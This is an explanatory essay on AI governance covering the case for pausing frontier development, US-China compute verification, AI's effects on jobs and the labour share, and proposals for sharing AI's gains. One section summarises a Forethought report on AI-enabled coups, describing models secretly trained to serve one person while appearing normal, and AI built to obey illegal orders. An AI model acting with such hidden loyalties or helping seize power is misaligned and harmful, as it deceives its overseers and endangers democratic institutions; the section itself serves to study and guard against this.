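| Several countries | A limit they agree on | The countries that sign | Any country that withdraws | Each government, to its own people where they can vote |

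### When waiting is worth it

Whoever decides has to judge whether a delay would do more good than harm. Suppose that waiting a year means losing one year of AI's benefits. The next model has a probability *p* of containing a hidden fault that would destroy 100 years of benefits, and a year of study has a 50% chance of revealing it. Waiting then saves an average of 0.5 × *p* × 100 = 50*p* years of benefits, which is more than the one year lost if *p* is above 2%.

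Changing the assumptions moves the threshold a long way:

| Assumption | Cost of waiting, in years of benefits | Expected saving | Waiting pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1 | 50*p* | 2% |
| Later benefits count for 3% less each year | 1 | 16*p* | 6% |
| Only the next 40 years matter | 1 | 20*p* | 5% |
| Deaths during the delay add four years to its cost | 5 | 50*p* | 10% |
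| Deaths count equally in every year | 5 | 250*p* | 2% |
| A 60% chance that a rival releases a model with the same fault | 1 | 20*p* | 5% |
| The same rival, plus a 10% chance of losing a lead worth 20 years | 3 | 20*p* | 15% |

The two rows on deaths show why people often disagree about delay. If AI would cure diseases, delaying it would let people die whom it could have saved, but a disaster would prevent every later cure. When both effects count, the threshold returns to 2%. The argument for hurrying therefore works only for people who give extra weight to those who would die during the delay, as someone might understandably do for a relative.

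A rival can cause the disaster that the cautious developer was trying to avoid. If the rival were certain to go ahead with the same fault, waiting would not prevent any harm. But if the developer found the fault and the rival acted on the warning, waiting would be as valuable as in the basic case. Developers who pause should therefore publish what they learn.

The chance of learning something matters just as much. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. If a year's study had only a 5% chance of revealing the fault, *p* would have to exceed 20% to justify the pause. A short delay is much easier to justify. At a *p* of 2%, Anthropic's six weeks would be worthwhile if they had about a 6% chance of revealing the fault.

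According to AP, Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That is higher than every threshold in the table, but it covers all the ways AI could go wrong, including many that a year's study would not reveal. The example also assumes that a pause creates no dangers of its own.

### What economists have found

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considered in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

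*g* > *δ* × *v*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the annual risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts *v* at 6. Because 10% is more than 6 × 1%, people should begin using the AI. As they get richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

In Jones's model, the best time to stop AI development depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If doubling a person's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, society should continue for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer, after running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, which is another standard assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. Jones also found that people would accept a far higher risk, roughly one in four, if AI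 halved death rates. People who agree on the danger could therefore still reasonably disagree about when to stop.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a society that learns about the risk as time passes without a disaster, whereas Jones's society knows the risk from the start. In their model, the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as confidence grows. If the damage from a disaster is large and rises with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because more depends on it when it fails. Companies that do not pay for all the harm adopt too quickly. A uniform tax helps but generally does not solve the problem, because the danger differs between industries.

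This is a good argument for restricting AI in hospitals or power grids before restricting it in advertising. It is less useful for frontier development, because Acemoglu and Lensman study how fast people adopt a technology, and a model can cause damage before anyone adopts it. Their result also depends on where knowledge comes from. Gan notes that when people learn by using a technology, as in work by the economist Joshua Gans, faster adoption is generally better. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster progress can reduce total risk if standing still is also dangerous.

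Two papers from 2026 deal more directly with pacing. Fudenberg and Koh model developers racing towards an externally fixed safety threshold. Koh and Sanguanmoo derive a speed limit that adapts as a company learns from building and from waiting. An adaptive limit resembles Amodei's waiting period, which regulators could lengthen if tests went badly. A fixed limit would be simpler to enforce, but legislators would have to guess the right speed in advance, and the Collingridge dilemma holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on.

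### The China objection

If the United States slowed down and China did not, China might build the most powerful AI first, and its government could then use AI for war or surveillance. This is one reason Amodei gives for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it.

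Amodei wants to protect America's lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing the theft of models, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A longer lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. But pursuing one would also make an agreement harder to reach, since China would have to accept limits on its AI from a country trying to keep it behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

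Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei does. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The request is fair because the China objection applies only to a pause that China does not join. Amodei's other reasons against a pause, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would also apply to a worldwide one. But people who doubt that developers can build AI safely have no reason to accept his conclusion.

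Supporters of a pause want the two countries to negotiate one. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wrote in a social media post quoted by Common Dreams that the obvious alternative to racing is to stop training new frontier models immediately and make a deal with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, argues that China worries about the same dangers. Even if he is right, each government could still suspect the other of cheating.

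An agreement would therefore need a way to check compliance, and the most promising way is to monitor computing power. Gan cites research finding that large amounts of computing power are detectable and that cloud providers can tell training a model from running one for customers. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a monitoring system that wouldn't reveal a developer's secrets. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips to see whether their records matched the developer's.

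The sample could be small. If a secret training run used a share *f* of a country's chips and inspectors examined *n* of them at random, their chance of catching it would be

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a training run used 1% of the chips, examining 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that was involved. But the inspectors would need records that are hard to fake and a complete list of chips, and smuggled chips would not be listed. Newer training methods also use much of their computing power to generate answers, which looks similar to serving customers. Inspectors could probably verify a ban on the largest training runs, but a limit on research using existing models would be much harder to police.

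In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks about AI, but not on limits to what either can build. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same month, proposes common measurements and incident reports as a basis for international standards, with the United States in the lead. Negotiators could use shared measurements to define limits on AI development.

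The United Nations includes countries that have no frontier developers but would suffer from an AI disaster. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI, and an annual meeting where governments discuss how to govern it. Neither can impose a limit. A binding resolution would have to come from the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

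### Whether a pause is a public decision

A company can stop its own work without the public's permission, just as it can close a factory. The democratic objection to the pauses of 2026 is about how they end. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out, and the people making the judgement have a large financial interest in concluding that AI can be built safely.

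Altman wrote on 30 November that society would soon face a choice about how far AI's intelligence should exceed that of people, NDTV Profit reported. But his company proposes standards that developers would share, and an agreement among developers is not a decision by society. Fithian wants a pause so that people can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed", which he says would take power away from industry leaders. *Obsolete* asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to letting governments have a say in its use. AI has far more peaceful uses than a bomb, but those uses do not give its makers a better claim to decide alone how much danger other people should face.

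A government-ordered pause could also be one executive's decision, and it would be as open to political abuse as a licence. Congress could reduce that danger by setting the conditions for a pause in law and having an independent agency apply them.

Congress would also have to decide whether a pause ends or continues if members later fail to agree. If the pause had an expiry date, the developers' allies could end it by blocking a vote to extend it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the pause lasts until the new agency exists, so opponents of AI could prolong it by delaying the agency. Because Congress is often deadlocked, this default might matter more than the vote to pause.

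## How AI shifts income and bargaining power

Elected governments listen to voters partly because they depend on voters' work and taxes. AI could weaken that dependence by shifting income from workers to owners of capital, in four steps. First, a firm uses AI for tasks it used to pay people to do. Output rises because the AI works faster or costs less. Some of the extra income pays for new kinds of work, such as checking what the AI has produced. Finally, workers lose bargaining power, because an employer who can use AI for the same work has less reason to agree to a raise.

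Workers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. A translator who charges $40 an hour will struggle to keep that rate once software does similar work for $2. Workers who are still hard to replace can sometimes win protection, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023. Studios still needed them, so their 148-day strike won a contract that forbids studios to use AI to write or rewrite scripts.

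### Total pay and the labour share

Workers' total pay depends on the size of the economy as well as on the labour share:

total pay = labour share × national income

The table gives five cases, starting from an income of 100.

| Case | Income | Labour share | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| AI raises income and the share holds | 120 | 60% | 72 | 48 |
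| Workers break even | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| The share falls further | 120 | 45% | 54 | 66 |
| The share falls and income barely rises | 102 | 45% | 45.9 | 56.1 |

In the fourth case, the country is 20% richer, but workers receive 10% less and owners receive 65% more. To break even, workers need a share equal to their old share multiplied by old income and divided by new income, which here is 60% × 100/120 = 50%. At a 45% share, income would have to reach 133 for workers to receive their original 60.

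Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) explains why labour's share of income changes. It treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. In the simplest version, every task receives an equal part of spending, so the labour share is the fraction of tasks that people do. If people do 60 of 100 tasks and AI takes over 15 of them, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%.

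Automation always lowers the labour share in this model, but it also raises income, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. Pay rises if the growth in income outweighs the fall in the share. New tasks for people push the share back up. If these tasks took 5% of spending in the example, the share would return to 50% and workers would break even at an income of 120. Workers do worst when a technology replaces them without raising output much, as a supermarket's self-checkout arguably does. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks roughly offset automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but offset only about half of it over the following 30 years.

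AI complements workers when it makes their remaining tasks more valuable, and replaces them when it does those tasks itself. The same tool can do both. For example, a coding assistant may make a senior engineer more productive and mean she no longer needs to hire a junior one.

New tasks help workers only if people do them. In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that AI might compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, whereas earlier machines automated narrow tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the calculator, which still needed somebody to decide what to calculate, but AI increasingly makes that decision too.

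Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the consequences in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, machines automate increasingly complex tasks. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a maximum complexity and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than investment provides equipment for them to use. Past recoveries from automation are therefore only limited evidence that workers would recover again, because they all happened while people could still move to tasks that machines could not do.

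### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence that AI is replacing workers comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

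Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

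The task model predicts that jobs will disappear where AI replaces workers, and there is some evidence of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand over whole tasks from those in which they mostly work alongside Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users handed over tasks, and was flat or rising where they worked alongside Claude. However, Claude classified the conversations, and later data were less clear for jobs that AI complements.

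Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the 19% gap. Employment in the exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic, so part of the later fall was a return to normal, although employment kept falling to well below its earlier level. When they compared only the most and least exposed groups, the gap was 18 percentage points, and it halved when they accounted for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the same gap was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The gap among ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms, may therefore overstate the national gap.

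Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring, because it makes beginners harder to train and supervise. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, analysed separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to nothing measurable. The two effects are hard to separate because AI and remote work affect largely the same office jobs. Junior hiring also began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

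Emanuel (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a post for the New York Fed, estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. She and her co-authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it covers changes only up to 2024. The Stanford gap has kept widening since then, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, which is harder to attribute to the shift to remote work in 2020. The gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home. AI probably explains some of it, but nobody can yet say how much.

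Other studies also disagree with each other. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. Lambert and Schindler's review cites a study in which starting pay for junior jobs fell by 6.3% at exposed firms. But it also cites Danish research that linked surveys of AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The Danish researchers measured whether people used AI, whereas most studies of exposure infer exposure from people's jobs.

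Studies inside firms find that AI can make workers more productive. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer-support agents resolve 15% more problems per hour, with beginners gaining the most. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analysed three experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers together and found that AI increased completed tasks by 26%. Neither result shows what will happen to jobs. A support centre whose agents resolve 15% more problems per hour would need 13% fewer agents to handle the same number of problems, but it would need more agents if lower costs brought in enough new customers. AI could also help the beginners a firm already employs while giving the firm less reason to hire others.

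### Aggregate employment and income

Large-scale job displacement by AI is still a forecast and has not appeared in aggregate employment. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), but they had added an average of 70,000 a month over the year, up from 9,700 in 2025. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that new claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in more than 57 years.

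Unemployment can stay low even if AI is affecting the job market. Retirements and stricter immigration policy have shrunk the workforce, so the economy needs at most about 40,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment from rising. Unemployment can also stay low when young people struggle to find a first job, because those who give up looking do not count as unemployed. The AI boom also creates jobs. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026, partly to build data centres, according to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Many of those jobs will end when construction is finished.

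Forecasters expect more disruption. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics predicts that job growth will slow to 50,000 a month in early 2027, partly because firms will use AI for work people had done. Goldman Sachs analysts think AI could displace 6–7% of jobs as it spreads but would also create new ones, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%*. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far but that the country should prepare for serious short-term disruption, Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported.

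The labour share in American business outside farming has already fallen from 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Kulveit and colleagues write that the American share has stayed around 60% for over a century, but their measure covers the whole economy.

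AI cannot explain most of the fall in US workers' share of GDP, which began around 2001. McGeever (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, attributes it to weaker bargaining power, globalisation and technological change in general. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*, Barr said that measurement problems account for part of the decline, but that a clear downward trend remains and the past year's fall was especially steep. AI may have contributed to that recent fall without replacing any workers, because profits from selling chips and computing power also raise the share going to capital.

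American workers' total pay rose even as the labour share fell. Income growth of about 14% is enough to offset a drop in the share from 60% to 52.8%, and the American economy has grown by much more than that since 2001. But workers gained less than they would have if the share had stayed the same. McGeever cites estimates that productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025, while hourly pay rose by 33%.

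A lower labour share would matter less if everyone owned similar amounts of capital. In the United States the richest 1% of households hold about a third of the wealth and the bottom half hold 2%, according to figures Barr cited. Most households would therefore lose more from lower pay than they would gain from higher profits.

### Why governments have needed their citizens

States have long relied on citizens for work, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliance was a major reason governments became responsive to citizens. A country that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Britain, for instance, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War.

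On this view, people influence governments deliberately, by voting and protesting, and also simply by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more. They describe how AI could remove this influence:

1. AI does most of the work, so governments collect most of their taxes from AI companies' profits.
2. Governments have less to gain from keeping people educated, healthy and content.
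3. AI takes over much of the army, the police and the civil service, so fewer officials are in a position to refuse an order.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.
5. Elections continue, but ignoring what voters want costs a government less.

This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps people involved in every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may hand military decisions to AI because it fears a rival will. Each step can also look like an improvement, with cheaper services and less crime. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

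The argument depends on AI outperforming people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while many tasks still needed people, governments would still need them too. The United States is not at step 1. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes, much of them levied on wages, supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue. A sustained fall in that share, with taxes on company profits making up the difference, would be an early sign that the argument's predictions were coming true.

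### What oil-rich states suggest

Some governments already depend mainly on income that their citizens do not produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most sell oil. A government with enough oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how it spends. It can also buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect.

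The evidence on oil is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income. But many oil states were autocracies before they found any oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

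Norway is the best-known counterexample. It had universal suffrage by 1913, found large amounts of oil in 1969, and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Its institutions were already strong enough to give voters control of the oil money. This is an encouraging precedent for established democracies, which would also have working elections and courts when the AI windfall arrived.

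But Norway's experience doesn't test the most worrying part of the argument, which is that a state might stop needing its people. Most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, and the country still needs them as nurses, teachers and soldiers. Oil provides some of the state's income, but it doesn't do people's work. If AI did both, Norwegians would have to rely on their institutions alone to hold the government to account.

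### Votes without wages

A citizen's vote does not depend on having a job. Pensioners, for example, earn little from work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. If millions of people lost their jobs to AI, they would have the time and a strong reason to organise as pensioners do.

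The comparison is limited because pensioners have usually paid into the system for decades, and workers who expect to retire one day support their claims. People who had never found a job because of AI could not appeal to past contributions. Even so, pensioners' success is strong evidence against the claim that people who are not economically useful must lose political power. It suggests that votes are enough to keep that power as long as the government respects election results.

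Whether voters keep control of their government can depend on people's work. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, a general strike shut down much of the country, and Kapp gave up after four days. The elected government returned because the plotters could not run the country without its workers. If AI had run the power stations and ministries, they would have kept operating during the strike.

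### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-enabled coups*, a report led by Tom Davidson at the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger. Such a coup would be faster than gradual disempowerment, and somebody would have to intend it. According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, and even established democracies are at risk. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* connects the two arguments. Democracy flourished partly because industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to remain competitive, and AI that replaced those citizens could reverse the trend.

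The report is about future AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks. It identifies three features of such AI that would make a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A president could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order with AI systems built to obey.
- **Secret loyalties.** A developer's chief executive, or an engineer, could train a model to serve them covertly. The model might behave normally for years while the government and the army came to rely on it.
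- **Exclusive access.** A few people could use the most capable AI to plan and carry out a coup while everyone else had only weaker models.

Exclusive access already exists in a limited form, since developers use their best models internally before anyone else can. The other two features depend on developers being able to control their models' goals. The break-ins of 2026 suggest they can't do this reliably, so plotters would run a real risk of their own AI acting against them. That might deter some of them, but it is poor protection, because a desperate leader might take the risk and better alignment methods would reduce it. An army also needs soldiers or machines to hold buildings and streets, which AI software alone does not provide.

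A coup could therefore remain difficult for some time after AI becomes better than people at planning one. The danger is still worth preparing for, because a successful coup would remove the means of correcting any other mistake about AI. Forethought recommends that developers forbid their models to help with coups and have auditors look for secret loyalties. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can control them all.

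### Whether cheap AI would spread power

AI might instead give ordinary people more power. Barr said competition could make it "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", which would give small businesses skills that only large ones could afford before. In politics, too, a tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer could use AI to read a planning law and draft an objection, and a local reporter could use it to search thousands of pages of contracts for signs of corruption.

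Cheap AI lowers prices for consumers, but it also lowers what employers will pay for any work the AI can do. A small business owner might gain while her bookkeeper loses. For most people, the outcome would depend on whether they had another source of income, such as shares or public benefits, when their skills lost value.

Equal access to a chatbot still leaves people unequal in other ways. A government has police, records on everyone and far more computing power, so the same model can do more for it than for a tenants' group. Citizens also benefit less if the public versions lag far behind those that developers and governments keep for themselves.

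Releasing every model immediately would close that gap but give criminals the same capabilities. As a compromise, Forethought's report suggests that developers share their best systems with several groups. If courts, legislators and independent auditors had the same models as the executive, they could check what it was doing, and dangerous capabilities would still not be available to everyone.

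## What a just distribution of the gains would require

Giving courts and auditors the same models as the executive would spread power over AI, but it would not settle who gets the income. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, called for urgent work on this problem in a four-sentence statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). According to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026), they warn of an upheaval larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, and call for institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Lichtenberg (2026) notes that the signatories, who include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, do not claim to have answers. That probably made it easier for so many people to sign, because people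 who agree that AI should benefit society can still disagree about who owes what to whom.

### Five standards of economic justice

The least demanding standard is that AI's total gains exceed its total losses. Economists call this the Kaldor–Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed it in 1939. The winners must gain enough to compensate the losers, but they don't have to do so. A stricter standard requires them to pay that compensation, so that nobody ends up worse off.

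The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that once everyone has equal basic liberties and a fair chance at good positions, inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. By this standard, a distribution of AI's gains that makes poor people slightly richer is still unjust if another workable arrangement would help them more. Rawls also preferred to spread ownership of capital widely from the start, instead of letting a few people own it and taxing them afterwards.

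Philosophers such as Philip Pettit argue that justice also requires freedom from domination, a principle that Wielinga and Buijsman apply to AI developers. A worker with only one possible employer is dominated even if that employer treats her well, because the employer could stop doing so.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick rejected judging a distribution by its pattern. He argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received through voluntary exchange, however unequal the result. In his view, taxing some people's earnings to benefit others violates their rights, although anyone who took property unjustly must make up for it.

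Suppose AI eliminates 10,000 office jobs in one region. The jobs paid $50,000 a year, and the workers find new ones that pay $30,000, so together they lose $200 million a year. Cheaper services save the region's million households $300 each, or $300 million in all, and the owners of the companies involved earn an extra $100 million.

| Standard | If the workers get nothing | If a tax on the winners gives the workers $200 million a year |
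|---|---|---|
| Total gains exceed losses | Just: $400 million against $200 million | Just, unless the tax destroys most of the gains |
| Losers receive compensation | Unjust | Just |
| The worst off do as well as possible | Unjust if a workable tax could help them more | Unjust if the money should have gone to people poorer than the office workers |
| Nobody can dominate others | Unjust if workers now depend on one employer | Unjust if somebody can stop the payments at will |
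| People keep what they earn by voluntary exchange | Just, if nobody broke a contract or stole anything | Unjust |

The first verdict depends on measuring gains in dollars. If doubling a person's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing whatever they earn, a worker whose income falls from $50,000 to $30,000 loses about 100 times as much wellbeing as a household with $60,000 gains by saving $300. The workers' total losses then slightly outweigh the gains to all million households, and including the owners' gains would not change that if the owners had incomes of $1 million or more. A technology can therefore enlarge the economy and still reduce total wellbeing if nobody helps those who lose income.

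### Steering AI and giving workers a say

The economists' statement puts steering first, since a tool that makes the office workers more productive might leave fewer of them needing compensation. Governments can steer through publicly funded research grants, prizes and purchasing, or through taxes. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more but software and equipment at about 10% in the 2010s, so a firm could save money by automating a job that a person did equally well. In their model, the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

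There is good evidence that prices can redirect innovation. A study of carmakers by Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that those facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technologies and fewer polluting ones. AI tools are harder to classify than electric motors and petrol engines, because the same model may help one employee and replace another. Taxing labour and machines equally would avoid the need to classify each tool. It would not stop a firm from replacing people with AI that is much cheaper even without a tax advantage.

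Workers often know which tasks an AI tool could usefully take over, so governments could require employers to consult them. German employees can elect a works council, and since 2021 a council that has to assess AI has been able to hire an expert at the employer's expense. Many German companies must also give workers seats on the supervisory board. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and just after a 1994 change in those rules. They found that worker directors did not reduce investment and may have increased it, but had little effect on pay. Works councils cannot protect freelancers, such as translators, when companies stop hiring them, because the councils represent only employees.

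### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining works best when it prepares people for particular jobs that employers want to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that screened applicants, trained them for one industry and helped them find work. These programmes raised earnings by roughly 12% to 34%. General training has a worse record. In 2017, a large federal experiment found no sign that offering people money for training raised their earnings within 30 months. Even the people who run good programmes have to guess which jobs will last, and a two-year course may prepare students for work that AI can do by the time they finish.

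Wage insurance pays people who take a worse-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. The United States offered it to workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, covering half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit, and found that those eligible returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The extra taxes they paid appeared to cover the programme's cost. Congress nevertheless let it close to new applicants in 2022.

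An office worker in the example would have received $10,000 from that programme while losing $40,000 over the two years. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes a more generous version in Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026). A "federal bridge" would make up the gap between old and new wages during the transition. In the example, that would cost $200 million a year. Wage insurance also does nothing for people who can't find a job, so its good record comes from an economy where other work was still available.

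### Taxes on profits, AI use and capital

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would pay for help like this through an AI Horizon Fund. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three taxes that would finance it, on digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits". The Treasury would start the fund with a $30 billion loan. The money would support small businesses and paid routes into jobs that rely on human judgement or physical presence, and would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of former pay for 26 weeks. An office worker who had earned $50,000 a year would get at least $18,750 if she stayed unemployed for all 26 weeks. If she then took a job that paid $20,000 a year less, the benefit would not cover any of that loss. Kelly's office gave Roll Call no estimate of what the taxes would raise, and by late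 September the bill had no co-sponsors.

Of the three taxes, the one on excess profits does the least damage in theory. If a company invests $100 billion and investors need a normal return of 10%, its first $10 billion of profit is untaxed. If it earns $25 billion, a 40% tax on the other $15 billion raises $6 billion and leaves the investment worthwhile. But somebody has to decide what return is normal for such a risky business, and there may be no excess profits to tax. The columnist Robb, in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, calls the premise that AI developers make oversized profits premature at best, and OpenAI's loss of about $5 billion in 2024 supports his view. If there are no excess profits, the tax raises nothing, so it does little harm unless the government has already promised to spend the revenue.

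A tax on AI use raises money even if developers make losses. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, which he said was against his own economic interest. The founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company would pay 10% on its use of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, a 3% tax on the company would raise just under $1 billion a year, or about $3 per US resident. Customers would probably pay much of it through higher prices. The tax would also fall equally on a hospital that uses AI to find tumours and a firm that uses it to dismiss staff. People running downloaded models on their own computers could avoid the tax.

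El-Sayed's automation levy would charge companies for each worker's worth of automation, which targets displacement more closely than a general tax on capital income would. But a company that never hired people for a task has no former headcount to compare with, so the levy might fall mainly on old firms and spare new ones that started with AI. A general tax on capital income would treat both alike. It would also cover the profits of companies that use AI, which matters if competition among developers keeps developers' profits low.

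### Cash payments

Cash payments go to people whether or not they can find work, and several trials have tested whether recipients stop working. In the largest recent American trial, which Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people with low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that the employment rate was about two percentage points lower in the $1,000 group, whose members worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their stress and food insecurity fell at first, but the improvement faded. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people who received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 worked slightly more than others, though a change in benefit rules during the trial makes that result hard to interpret.

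These trials are good evidence that most people don't stop working when they receive a modest income for a few years. They are much weaker evidence about a permanent payment to everyone, which could change wages, prices and people's life plans. The few thousand recipients also didn't have to fund the payments. Paying $1,000 a month to all 342 million US residents would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of federal spending in 2025.

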